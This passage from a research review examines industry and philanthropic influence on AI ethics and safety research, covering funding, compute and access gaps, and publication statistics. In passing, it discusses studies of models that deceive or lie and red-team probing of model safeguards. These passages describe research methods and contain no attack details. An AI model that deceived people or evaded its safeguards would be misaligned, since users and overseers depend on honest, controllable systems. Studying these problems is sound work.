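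The result may well be correct. The paper disclosed the funding and the limits on the auditors' work, and stated that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues object mainly to the question the audit addressed. They wanted the auditors to challenge the company's definition of fairness and to consider what a rejected applicant could do about an unfavourable score. They also think the team would probably not have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit. That is a guess, but Oostrom's findings on unpublished drug trials make it a reasonable one.

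Young and colleagues also counted the conference's ties to industry. Six of its eleven sponsors in 2021 were technology companies, and at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology companies. One of the audit's authors was on the executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. None of this shows how typical the Pymetrics audit was.

### Attempts to go further in social media research

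Researchers who study social media also depend on companies for data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both the field's industry ties and its topics. They collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and checked whether any author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written a paper with their staff. They found such a tie for 49% of the articles, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. An article counted if even one author had a tie, and only 21% of individual authors did.

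Bak-Coleman and West's team then grouped the articles into five topics by the references they shared. In three topics, the share with company ties was about what chance would produce. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This pattern would suit a company that wanted to blame its users rather than its product. But the team points out that companies may have chosen researchers who were already interested in misinformation, so the pattern doesn't show whether companies changed what researchers studied. The team did not compare findings within a topic.

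Bak-Coleman and colleagues have only examples to suggest that funders affect what researchers conclude. In their 2025 paper, they contrast two pieces of research involving Meta. In a study of how its platform benefits well-being, the company used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.1. In a collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, the researchers used a stricter standard and corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so they reported no significant effect. The result would have been significant under the well-being study's threshold, even after the correction.

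The contrast is suggestive, but correcting for many tests is good practice, and the election team may just have been more careful. Two studies that critics picked out can't establish a pattern.

### Why the drug-trial method is hard to copy

Oostrom's method needs many trials of the same products, with different funders and an agreed measure of success. AI research rarely has all of these. Developers replace models within months, so the version a second team wants to test may be out of date before its grant arrives. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. The two deception tests from 2026 gave conflicting results for the same models, with no sign that funding was the reason. Differences like that could easily hide a funding effect as large as the one Oostrom found.

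Many AI papers introduce a method and do not judge a product, so they have no conclusion that a sponsor would obviously prefer. Unpublished work is another obstacle. Oostrom could use records of unpublished trials from regulators, registries and drug companies, but AI has no comparable record of unpublished tests.

It would be easier to compare researchers' publications before and after they join companies, as Bosten and Kleinberg propose. This would help show whether companies change researchers' work or attract people who already do that kind of work, although some people change jobs because their interests have already shifted. A direct test of whether funding affects conclusions would require giving several teams with different funders the same model and the same question, and publishing every result.

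### Philanthropists and the safety field

Researchers who depend on philanthropists have a reason to agree with them about which dangers matter, even though philanthropists usually have no product to protect. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that effective altruism and concern about human extinction drew several overlapping groups into a single research community with its own values and methods. Its evidence comes from online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with a typical path, in which a student joins a reading group, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading safety papers on the same forums.

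Roytburg and Miller also describe the field's path as heavily influenced by effective altruism. The chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* adds that the movement's donors have focused unusually heavily on technical problems, such as explaining opaque models and aligning them with human values, and less on social ones. In these accounts, forums and career programmes attract people who already worry about extinction, then steer them towards particular questions.

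The usual reply is that the donors paid for research on questions that others neglected. The best example is pandemic preparedness. In the years before COVID-19, Coefficient Giving, the largest safety donor, gave $40 million to Johns Hopkins University and other institutions for research on it (34th Street, 2026). *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. It examines the safety research that companies are likely to do anyway, to help governments and philanthropists decide what else needs support.

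The claim and the reply can both be true, since a donor who pays for research on a neglected question is openly steering research. The two sides disagree over whether the questions deserved the money and whether they crowded out others. The pandemic grants show that these donors once spotted a serious gap early. The grants are weaker evidence of the donors' judgement on AI, because the outcome the donors fear there has not happened.

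Few conference papers on safety acknowledge funding from Coefficient, yet interpretability and alignment, two problems the donors favoured, are among the field's largest topics by number of papers. The donors may have influenced many researchers they did not fund. Companies and academics may also have taken up these topics for their own reasons, since a model that people can understand and direct is a better product.

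There is little evidence beyond personal testimony on whether funders change what researchers conclude. Two researchers who criticised the methods of existential-risk studies said they lost collaborators and mentors in disputes over their paper, including over whether funders would turn against them. They published it anyway, and their account is more about fear of losing funding than actual losses. The political scientist Daniel Drezner wants other foundations to fund work on existential risk because he expects that scholars will otherwise gravitate towards rich technologists and avoid contradicting them.

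Funders are more likely to influence researchers who have few other sources of money. Safety researchers built much of their field outside universities, which, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, freed them from academia's problems but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. A safety nonprofit that loses Coefficient's support can't easily replace it. A donor who fears extinction has some interest in alarming results, as a company has an interest in reassuring ones. A fair test would compare the findings of donors' and companies' grantees who study the same model.

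### The case for company money

Abdalla and Abdalla favour "sequestration", which means ending or sharply limiting financial relationships between companies and academics. A drawback is that companies' internal research budgets are far larger than those of even the best-funded university laboratories, and some of the work they fund benefits everyone. For instance, Meta created PyTorch, a software library that many AI researchers use.

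Academics who work with companies also learn which problems arise in real products, and have a better chance of getting a company to act on their findings. Bosten and Kleinberg cite Italian research in which company funding was associated with higher academic output up to a point, after which the benefit vanished.

Access is the hardest of these benefits to replace. The Northeastern team could read Pymetrics' source code only because the company allowed it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticize the companies but reject a complete separation for this reason. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies treat as trade secrets. They propose legislation that would force companies to give access to academics who have no ties to them.

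### How well the usual safeguards work

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, and authors often neglect it. Among the 227 social media articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a company tie recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules. Editors with recent company ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of those ties appeared in print. In language processing, Bosten and Kleinberg found that the field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts at its conferences. FAccT introduced more detailed funding statements in 2022.

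Fully disclosing a tie to a company does not remove it. The Pymetrics authors disclosed theirs, and the company still called the audit independent. Disclosure does make later research easier. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (2025) describes software that extracted company ties from 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. Such a tool can find only the ties that authors have declared.

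A gift without conditions prevents a company from dictating a particular project, but the company can still choose a recipient who is already inclined to do the work it wants. Recipients who hope for a second gift may also be careful about what they publish. These gifts are hard to trace. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors and found that public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

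Pooling money from several companies reduces each one's influence, but it doesn't help when they all want the same answer. The tobacco council, for example, was a pooled fund. Having an independent body pick the projects, as NSF did in its programme with Amazon, protects better against that influence.

Registration, in which researchers publish their plan before they start, has the best evidence behind it. From 2005, leading medical journals would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it in advance, and Oostrom found a significantly smaller sponsorship effect after that. Other habits in medical research changed at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole reduction.

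Preregistration may also work less well when a company controls the data, since the company can look at the results before anyone registers a plan. The academics and Meta staff who studied the 2020 election registered their analyses in advance. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced the material the researchers wanted to study. The journals' reviewers did not know about the measures when they approved the work.

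## Computing power, data, model access and staff

Some bias and safety studies cost a few hundred dollars, while others cost more than most universities can afford. The cost depends mainly on whether a researcher only needs to query a model or has to examine its internals or retrain it. Companies own most of the computing power and decide who gets access to the leading models. Universities are better placed to run studies on people, and some of their staff have more freedom to choose what they research.

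### Two studies and what they need

Suppose a researcher tests whether a chatbot scores job applicants differently by race and sex. The researcher writes 500 CVs and submits each one under 20 names, five typical of each of four groups, for a total of 10,000 queries. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If a query takes about 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $3, the test costs $30. Because a model's answers vary, the researcher might run every query ten times, which would cost $300. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) put the usual cost of computational work at under $1,000 per paper.

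Only the name changes between versions of a CV, so a consistent gap in scores must come from the name. Names also hint at class and age, so the researcher has to choose them carefully.

Suppose a safety researcher suspects that models learn to deceive partly from stories about deceitful machines. The researcher could test this directly by training one model on text that includes such stories and another on the same text without them. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated how long training takes on university equipment by timing a few steps and extrapolating. Their main example is Pythia-1B, a small open language model with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One run takes 18 days on four A100s, which are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) made for data centres. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000.

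The two models would therefore take 36 days. Training each version three times, to separate a real effect from chance, would take 108 days. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a single run takes 170 days on the same machine. These estimates assume carefully tuned software; with default settings, Pythia-1B takes 41 days. A model as small as Pythia-1B probably couldn't handle the email and shopping tasks in AgentDecept, so the result might not apply to models that can.

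Reading a model's internal activity is cheaper, because the researcher only has to run the model. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a desktop GPU that cost $1,300 in 2024. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 A100s. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce that to seven A100s, but compression can change the model's behaviour.

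| Need | Name test on a public chatbot | Retraining a small model | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A laptop and up to a few hundred dollars in fees | Four data-centre GPUs for at least five weeks | Almost any researcher can afford the name test; companies and better-equipped university groups can retrain a small model |
| Access | An ordinary paid account | The training code and full control of the model | Developers have this for their own models; anyone has it for a few fully open ones, such as Pythia |
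| Data | Realistic CVs and well-chosen names | The original training text, and a way to find the stories in it | Researchers can write CVs; developers rarely release training text |
| People | Someone who knows statistics and hiring discrimination | Engineers who can keep a long training run going | Universities have the first; companies employ most of the second |

### The computing gap

In *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the gap between companies and universities, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* repeats their main figures. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, and size is a rough guide to computing power. Canada's national computing platform was meeting only 20% of academic demand for GPUs. In Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*,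 Thompson says that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model for comparison, which takes resources.

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Of the respondents, 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread one job across several machines, which rules out the largest models however many GPUs the cluster has. The team recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Resources varied enormously, from a professor at an American liberal arts college with four desktop GPUs in one computer to Swiss universities that were about to share 10,000 H100s, the generation after the A100.

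The gap has since widened. The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year and private ones 2.7-fold. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. These figures overstate the gap in computing power for research, because companies use many of their chips to run products and rent others out, including to universities.

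The gap between companies and universities is clearest in who builds leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 87 notable models from companies in 2025 and one from academia.

Computing power matters less for the average paper. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more computing power tended to get more citations, but found no strong link between computing power and whether the authors worked in academia or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) based the conclusion in its title on language-processing papers. However, both studies could only look at completed work, so they missed any project that a professor dropped for a less expensive one because retraining a model cost too much.

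The gap in research spending among universities is also growing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey of American computing departments that grant PhDs. In the latest year, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but barely changed at the 25th.

The main public scheme in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models. NSF started a pilot in January 2024 with companies such as NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

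In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR permanently. The money covers operations and coordination but not research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the whole scheme. Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF announced the centre in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

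Well-equipped universities also benefit most from shared computers. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the time on national academic computers between 2014 and 2023.

### What each level of access can establish

Most outside researchers can only send queries to a company's model. Queries can prove that a failure exists, for example by producing a usable nerve-agent recipe, but they can't rule out failures, because an untried prompt might still cause one. The tester often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The company may also update the model, after which nobody can repeat the test.

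Researchers can use fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, to answer some questions that they can't answer by querying the model. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill or may have learned not to use it. If a small amount of extra training brings the skill out, the model probably had most of it already. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to test how easily someone could remove a safeguard. Some companies sell fine-tuning for their closed models, but they choose which models to offer and can reject a customer's training examples.

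Researchers who have a model's weights can record and change its internal activity. This lets them test whether a pattern that appears whenever the model lies causes the lies or merely accompanies them. If suppressing the pattern stops the lies and leaves other behaviour the same, that is good evidence that the pattern causes them. Saved weights also don't change, so another team can repeat the experiment years later.

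Finding the cause of a model's behaviour usually also requires access to its training data. Without that data, Buolamwini and Gebru could not determine what caused the errors in the face-analysis products.

Records of real use show how often a harm occurs and whom it affects. Without them, researchers using the name test might find a large bias in a set-up that no employer uses, or miss one in a set-up that thousands use. Usually only developers and their business customers have these records, and they have both privacy and commercial reasons not to share them.

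*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that requires at least open-ended queries and ideally access to a model's internals. Outsiders rarely see a closed model's internals, apart from the few evaluators who work inside a developer.

### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

Even testing a model only by sending it prompts can break a company's rules. Terms of service for commercial models commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards, reverse-engineering the model or training a competing model on its answers. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help make a nerve agent may send the same prompts as someone who wants to make one. The company can suspend the account in either case, and some researchers also fear legal action.

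In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer a "safe harbour" for good-faith research. A company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would also protect their accounts from suspension, or at least give them a fair appeal. Universities or another outside body could vet the researchers, so that a company couldn't admit only friendly ones. Many software companies already made similar promises to people who looked for security holes, but those promises often didn't clearly cover tests for biased or dangerous answers.

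Companies can't easily tell which requests for exemptions are made in good faith. If a company exempts anyone who claims to be a researcher, other people can get around its safeguards by making the same claim. Vetting reduces that risk, but it takes time and may exclude independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

Developers have adopted only parts of the proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing that companies can adopt. Adan and colleagues still describe loss of access and legal threats as risks for people who probe models.

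Developers have put more visible effort into access programmes. *After the Award* (2026) cites several from OpenAI and Anthropic, including schemes for outside researchers and plans for scientists. Free credits make a study cheaper, but the company decides who gets them, and a researcher without an award has no more protection than before.

### What open-weight models do and do not solve

Open-weight models remove several of these obstacles. A researcher can download one, read its internal activity, retrain it and keep the exact version. Nobody can suspend access to a downloaded copy, although some licences restrict its use. For researchers outside companies, an open-weight model is often the only practical choice for studying how deception works inside a model.

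A finding about an open model may not hold for a closed one. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 developers released 45 of 95 notable models only through an API, which lets software send queries to a company's servers. A researcher can develop a test for deception on an open model, but if the test reads the model's internal activity, running it on a closed model requires that model's weights.

Developers that release a model's weights don't usually release what others need to retrace how they made it. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and made it fully open for only four. A university that downloads a trillion-parameter model also still needs the GPUs to run it. Because people can run a downloaded model privately, its developer may know little about how they use it.

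### When the evaluator depends on someone else's resources

Researchers who depend on others for access can also have less say in what to test. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, recording who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access. Where African researchers led the design but depended on others for these resources, they were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

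Researchers don't always need much computing power to work independently. Sunbird AI in Uganda controlled a study of speech recognition that used about 20 GPU-hours, paid for by a foundation grant. By contrast, the research community Masakhane designed a test called Uhura and ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models, partly with free credits from OpenAI. It had no documented right to renew the credits, so it could not count on testing the next models.

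More hardware would not have changed some of the other projects. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound study, but researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed it, using a single consumer GPU. In a joint government test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models itself, but there is none for Canada either, so national income can't fully explain the division of labour.

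### How people move between sectors

Companies hire most new AI PhDs. In North America, their share rose from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020, according to Brookings. Stanford HAI puts it at 62.75% in 2024, with 31.59% going to academia.

Stanford HAI describes industry's share of new PhDs as flat since 2022, but *AI in Academia*, a commentary on the index, gives a peak of 77% that year. The figures are consistent if the number of graduates joining companies, rather than the share, stayed flat. The number of new PhDs rose by 22% in two years, and all of the growth went to academia, so an unchanged number of industry recruits would fall from 77% of the total to about 63%. Universities' share has therefore risen, but companies still hire about twice as many new PhDs.

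People who change jobs take contacts and unwritten knowledge with them. In *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped co-authorship on 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students ranked authors by how often they lie on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. Fewer than 10% of authors had several affiliations across the papers, but they made up more than 60% of the top quarter. Most authors with several affiliations had moved in mid-career, often between universities and companies.

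The students conclude that these people keep the network connected. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because an author needs at least two papers to show a change of affiliation, and authors with more papers also tend to have more co-authors. A better test would compare movers with other authors who had written as many papers, or check whether the network breaks apart without the movers.

The choice of papers may also have affected the result. The students compiled the list by hand from landmark papers, reading lists and online forums. Universities appeared more central than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although those companies produced the most papers per institution. One commenter suggested that fellowship programmes might explain this, because they borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that fellows might also list their university instead of the programme,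 and said they would check.

### What universities can offer

Studies of people need ethics review, in which a committee checks the risks to participants and whether they have properly agreed to take part. Universities have standing committees for this. Interviewees told Bo and colleagues that companies and nonprofits often have no formal equivalent, which makes it harder to study high-risk subjects. A policy manager at one nonprofit gets around this by funding fellowships for university students. Organisations can also pay an independent board to review their studies.

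Two interviewees cited a Facebook experiment, published in 2014, as an ethical failure. The company altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without specifically asking them, to see whether this affected their moods. Academics helped write the paper, but Cornell University's review board decided that its rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. A partnership with a university therefore doesn't guarantee an ethics review.

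Ethics review takes time, and studies of people are already expensive. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to such studies, followed by funding and finding participants. They rated ethics compliance well below these, although technical researchers, who tend to have less experience of it, found it harder than social scientists did. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Most respondents were academics recruited through one conference, so the survey provides little evidence of how companies see the problem.

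Universities also offer tenure, a permanent post that a professor can normally lose only for serious misconduct or in a financial emergency. A tenured professor can publish an unwelcome finding about a company without risking their salary. Companies and nonprofits rarely offer anything similar. But tenure doesn't provide model access or computing power, and it doesn't cover the students and temporary researchers who do much of the work. One PhD student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser only wanted better benchmark scores, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they thought important.

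Professors also have to win grants to get tenure. Allen and Taufer argue that this pushes them towards questions funders will support, even when the professors think another question matters more. The pressure is growing, since the share of proposals that NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year.

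## How much companies and universities publish, and on what

Universities publish more papers on bias and safety than companies do, but papers from the leading AI companies receive far more citations. Companies concentrate on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, while universities produce most of the work on bias and social effects. The size of these gaps depends heavily on which companies a study includes, how it defines the field and how it counts a paper with authors from both sectors.

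### Ways of counting a paper

Suppose a paper has four authors. One works at a company, one has posts at both a company and a university, and two work at universities.

In an any-affiliation count, a paper belongs to a sector if at least one author works in it. A paper with both company and university authors is counted in both sectors, so their shares can add up to more than 100%.

A fractional count divides the credit. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, give each author an equal part of the paper and then split that part equally among the author's affiliations. They call the companies' total the author-weighted affiliation count, or AWA:

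AWA = (1/n) × Σ (company affiliations of author i ÷ all affiliations of author i)

Here n is the number of authors, and the sum runs over all of them. For the four authors above, the terms are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. They add up to 1.5, so the AWA is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler fractional method that allows each author only one affiliation. Companies get half the credit for the paper if the second author counts under the company, and a quarter if that author counts under the university.

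A lead-institution count assigns each paper entirely to the institution that seems to have led the work. In machine learning, this is usually the first author's institution.

A citation-weighted count measures how much other researchers have cited an institution's papers. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so Ahmed and colleagues divide each paper's citations by its age in years plus one. In 2022, a paper from 2020 with 300 citations would score 300 ÷ 3, or 100, and one from 2022 with 40 citations would score 40. An institution's total is the sum of its papers' scores.

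| Counting rule | Companies' credit for the four-author paper |
|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 1 |
| Papers with company authors only | 0 |
| Fractional, using all affiliations | 0.375 |
| Fractional, with one affiliation per author | 0.25 or 0.5 |
| Lead institution | 1 if a company led the work, otherwise 0 |

The rule for deciding which papers count as company papers can change a result tenfold. In Bosten and Kleinberg's language-processing data, companies' share falls from 27.65% to 2.68% if a paper counts only when every author works at a company.

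Every rule depends on knowing where the authors work, and this information is often missing. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 44,832 AI preprints (papers researchers post online without waiting for peer review) from 2025, but could not establish the affiliations for 16,462. When they checked 50 of these by hand, 62% had only university authors and 30% had authors from both sectors. That is close to the split among the papers they could classify, so the missing data probably don't distort the overall shares much.

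Institutions that are neither companies nor universities are harder to classify. When Maganur and Kejriwal had only email addresses, they counted government addresses as academic and left some nonprofit ones as unknown. Ahmed and colleagues' list of leading AI firms includes Sandia National Laboratories, which the US government owns. A safety nonprofit such as Redwood Research, or a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could therefore be counted in either sector or in neither.

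### Companies' share of AI research as a whole

Companies write a small share of all AI research but a large share of the papers at the best-known conferences. In *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) examined about 77,000 journal and conference papers published since 2012 and found that about 7% had a company author. Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of papers with a company author at ten leading AI conferences rose from 29% in 2018 to 37% in 2022.

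The rise may not have continued, and it may not have happened everywhere. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. Four of these five conferences are also among Ahmed and colleagues' ten. The other six on Ahmed's list cover computer vision, language processing and data mining, so the company share may have risen at those while falling at the general conferences. Bosten and Kleinberg's figures fit this explanation, since they show a steep rise in company papers at EMNLP, one of the language conferences.

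Maganur and Kejriwal's figures imply that, in both 2021 and 2025, slightly more than a third of AI preprints had a company author, once papers with unknown affiliations are allocated according to the hand checks. The numbers of company-only and university-only preprints each grew about 3.5-fold in that time. Companies and universities collaborated less often than they would have if authors had teamed up at random.

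Companies' conference papers are about as well documented as those from universities. Coakley and colleagues checked whether papers gave seven kinds of information that help other researchers repeat an experiment, such as code, data and hardware, and compared the sectors on each item for each conference and year. Papers with company authors did better in 200 comparisons and purely academic papers in 177, a difference that could be due to chance. Universities were ahead until 2017, and companies have been ahead since. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the company researchers who still publish at conferences may be those who work much like academics.

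### Company research on ethics

Ahmed and colleagues collected the peer-reviewed papers published from 2010 to 2022 by 1,771 companies that hold a US patent in AI. Of the 519 companies that had published any AI paper, 34.5% had published at least one on responsible AI. They revised the study in January 2026 but did not add data from after 2022.

The 34.5% figure gives every company the same weight, whatever its business. The 100 companies with the most AI papers include Microsoft, IBM and Google, but also Exxon Mobil, Halliburton, Pfizer and Lockheed Martin. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. It is not surprising if an oil company has never written about fairness, so the figure is a poor guide to the companies that build chatbots.

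Ahmed and colleagues also compared these 100 companies with 100 leading US universities. Responsible AI made up a smaller share of AI research at the companies than at the universities, although IBM, Google and Microsoft published it at rates similar to those of elite universities. The gap was about the same size when papers were weighted by citations.

To sort almost six million papers, the team trained software on 930 examples of responsible AI research, mostly from three ethics conferences, and 6,425 other papers, including many from ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. The software based 70% of its decision on the abstract and 30% on the title and the name of the journal or conference. A fairness paper at NeurIPS was therefore less likely to count as responsible AI research, because the software had learned to associate NeurIPS with other kinds of work. Research on alignment or interpretability, which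 often appears at the same conferences, was probably even less likely to count.

The comparison came out the same way when the team used a language model instead, and when they searched for keywords that experts had suggested. Keyword searches can return irrelevant papers, and these returned one about "proportional fairness" in WiFi networks.

Another reason the university total may be too high is that it probably includes some economics papers with little connection to AI. Few companies would have published such papers. Ahmed and colleagues collected papers from every university department and grouped the responsible AI papers by vocabulary. For the group they call "Equitable AI", the list of most typical words begins with poverty, inequality, income, economic and poor.

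The three ethics conferences allow a cleaner comparison because all their papers count as responsible AI, so no software has to classify them. FAccT, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and EAAMO (on equity and access in algorithms) published 851 papers between 2018 and 2022. Companies had an author on 20% to 23% of these papers each year, with no upward trend, while their share at the general conferences was rising. The AWA count showed the same pattern. Companies' share of responsible AI papers at the general conferences was also flat, so they had not simply moved their ethics research there.

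Ahmed and colleagues also report that more than 250 companies took part in each of the ten general conferences, compared with 33 at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO. This contrast is less informative because the conferences differ so much in size. FAccT had 383 papers in the data and ICML had more than 16,000, so ICML had room for many more companies.

The few companies that publish on ethics are prominent in the field. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three conferences had a company author, more than twice the companies' share of all papers at those conferences. Six of the 50 had only company authors. Google had authors on ten of the 50 and Microsoft on nine. Ahmed and colleagues point out that companies may choose to publish only their best work, which would raise their average.

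### Company research on safety

Strauss and colleagues studied a narrower and more recent set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, mainly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

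The companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, by fractional count. But the company papers were cited 119,845 times, an average of 78 per paper, and the university papers 78,858 times, an average of 22. Google DeepMind, which in these data includes the rest of Google, published 969 of the company papers and had more citations than any four of the universities combined. OpenAI published only 64 papers, which averaged 278 citations each.

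A few famous papers can dominate totals like these. The data leave out OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, whose citations, about 13,000, would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. Färber and Tampakis found a similar gap in earlier AI research, where papers with only company authors averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times the average for universities. They also warn that a few very successful papers distort the averages.

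Citations also measure use as much as quality, since researchers who build on a company's model normally cite the paper that introduced it. Hartmann and Henkel (2020), which Färber and Tampakis review, found no significant citation advantage for company papers at five AI conferences between 2004 and 2016. The advantage may therefore be fairly recent, dating from when companies began releasing large models that were widely used.

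Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as research on safety and reliability. By fractional count, universities had 438 of these papers and companies 255, or 12% of all university papers and 16% of all company papers. The appendix seems to present 3,140 for universities and 1,272 for companies as totals for all generative AI research, but these figures must exclude the safety papers, because adding them gives exactly the full totals of 3,578 and 1,527.

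### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that companies neglect responsible AI compared with universities. Strauss and colleagues measured something different, and their figures show companies devoting a larger share of their research to safety and reliability than universities do.

| | Ahmed and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ethical, social and legal effects of AI | Reducing harm and making models reliable, including alignment, testing, security and bias |
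| Share of what | AI research of all kinds | Research on generative AI |
| Years | 2010 to 2022 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Companies | 1,771 patent holders, with the top 100 in the main comparison | Five leading AI developers |
| Universities | 100 | Six |
| Type of publication | Peer-reviewed papers only | Papers and preprints, plus research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites |

The definitions probably matter most. Strauss and colleagues count a paper on training a chatbot to follow instructions as safety and reliability research, because they include work that makes a model helpful and functional. Ahmed and colleagues' software would most likely have classed it as ordinary AI research. Companies publish a lot of this work because it also improves their products.

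The choice of companies widens the difference. The five in Strauss and colleagues' study are Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed and colleagues had already found that Google and Microsoft published responsible AI research at about the rate of elite universities. OpenAI and Anthropic, which say that safety is part of their purpose, were both missing from Ahmed and colleagues' top 100.

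Strauss and colleagues also counted research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but did not collect similar posts from universities. The two companies had 126 of the 1,527 company papers. If about two-thirds of those 126 were on safety, the other three companies would have the same 12% safety share as the universities. Strauss and colleagues do not give this breakdown, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone could easily account for the companies' lead of four percentage points.

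Both results can be true because most companies that use AI publish nothing about its social effects, while a few large developers publish a good deal about how to control and test their models.

### What each sector writes about

Company papers on responsible AI are more technical than university papers. Ahmed and colleagues compared the abstracts of 391 papers with only company authors and 10,408 with only university authors. Company papers focused on bias, fairness in algorithms, explaining a model's decisions, and how people interact with AI. University papers gave more space to moral questions, accountability, human rights and inequality. Both sectors wrote about privacy. Part of the difference must come from the economics and philosophy papers in the university data, but the difference also appeared when the team looked only at the three ethics conferences.

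Ahmed and colleagues describe the companies' range of topics as narrow. In their appendix, company papers at the ethics conferences covered four of ten topics in 2018 and seven by 2022, while university papers went from eight to ten. But companies published at most 49 papers without university co-authors at these conferences over the five years, or about ten a year, so they could hardly have covered every topic.

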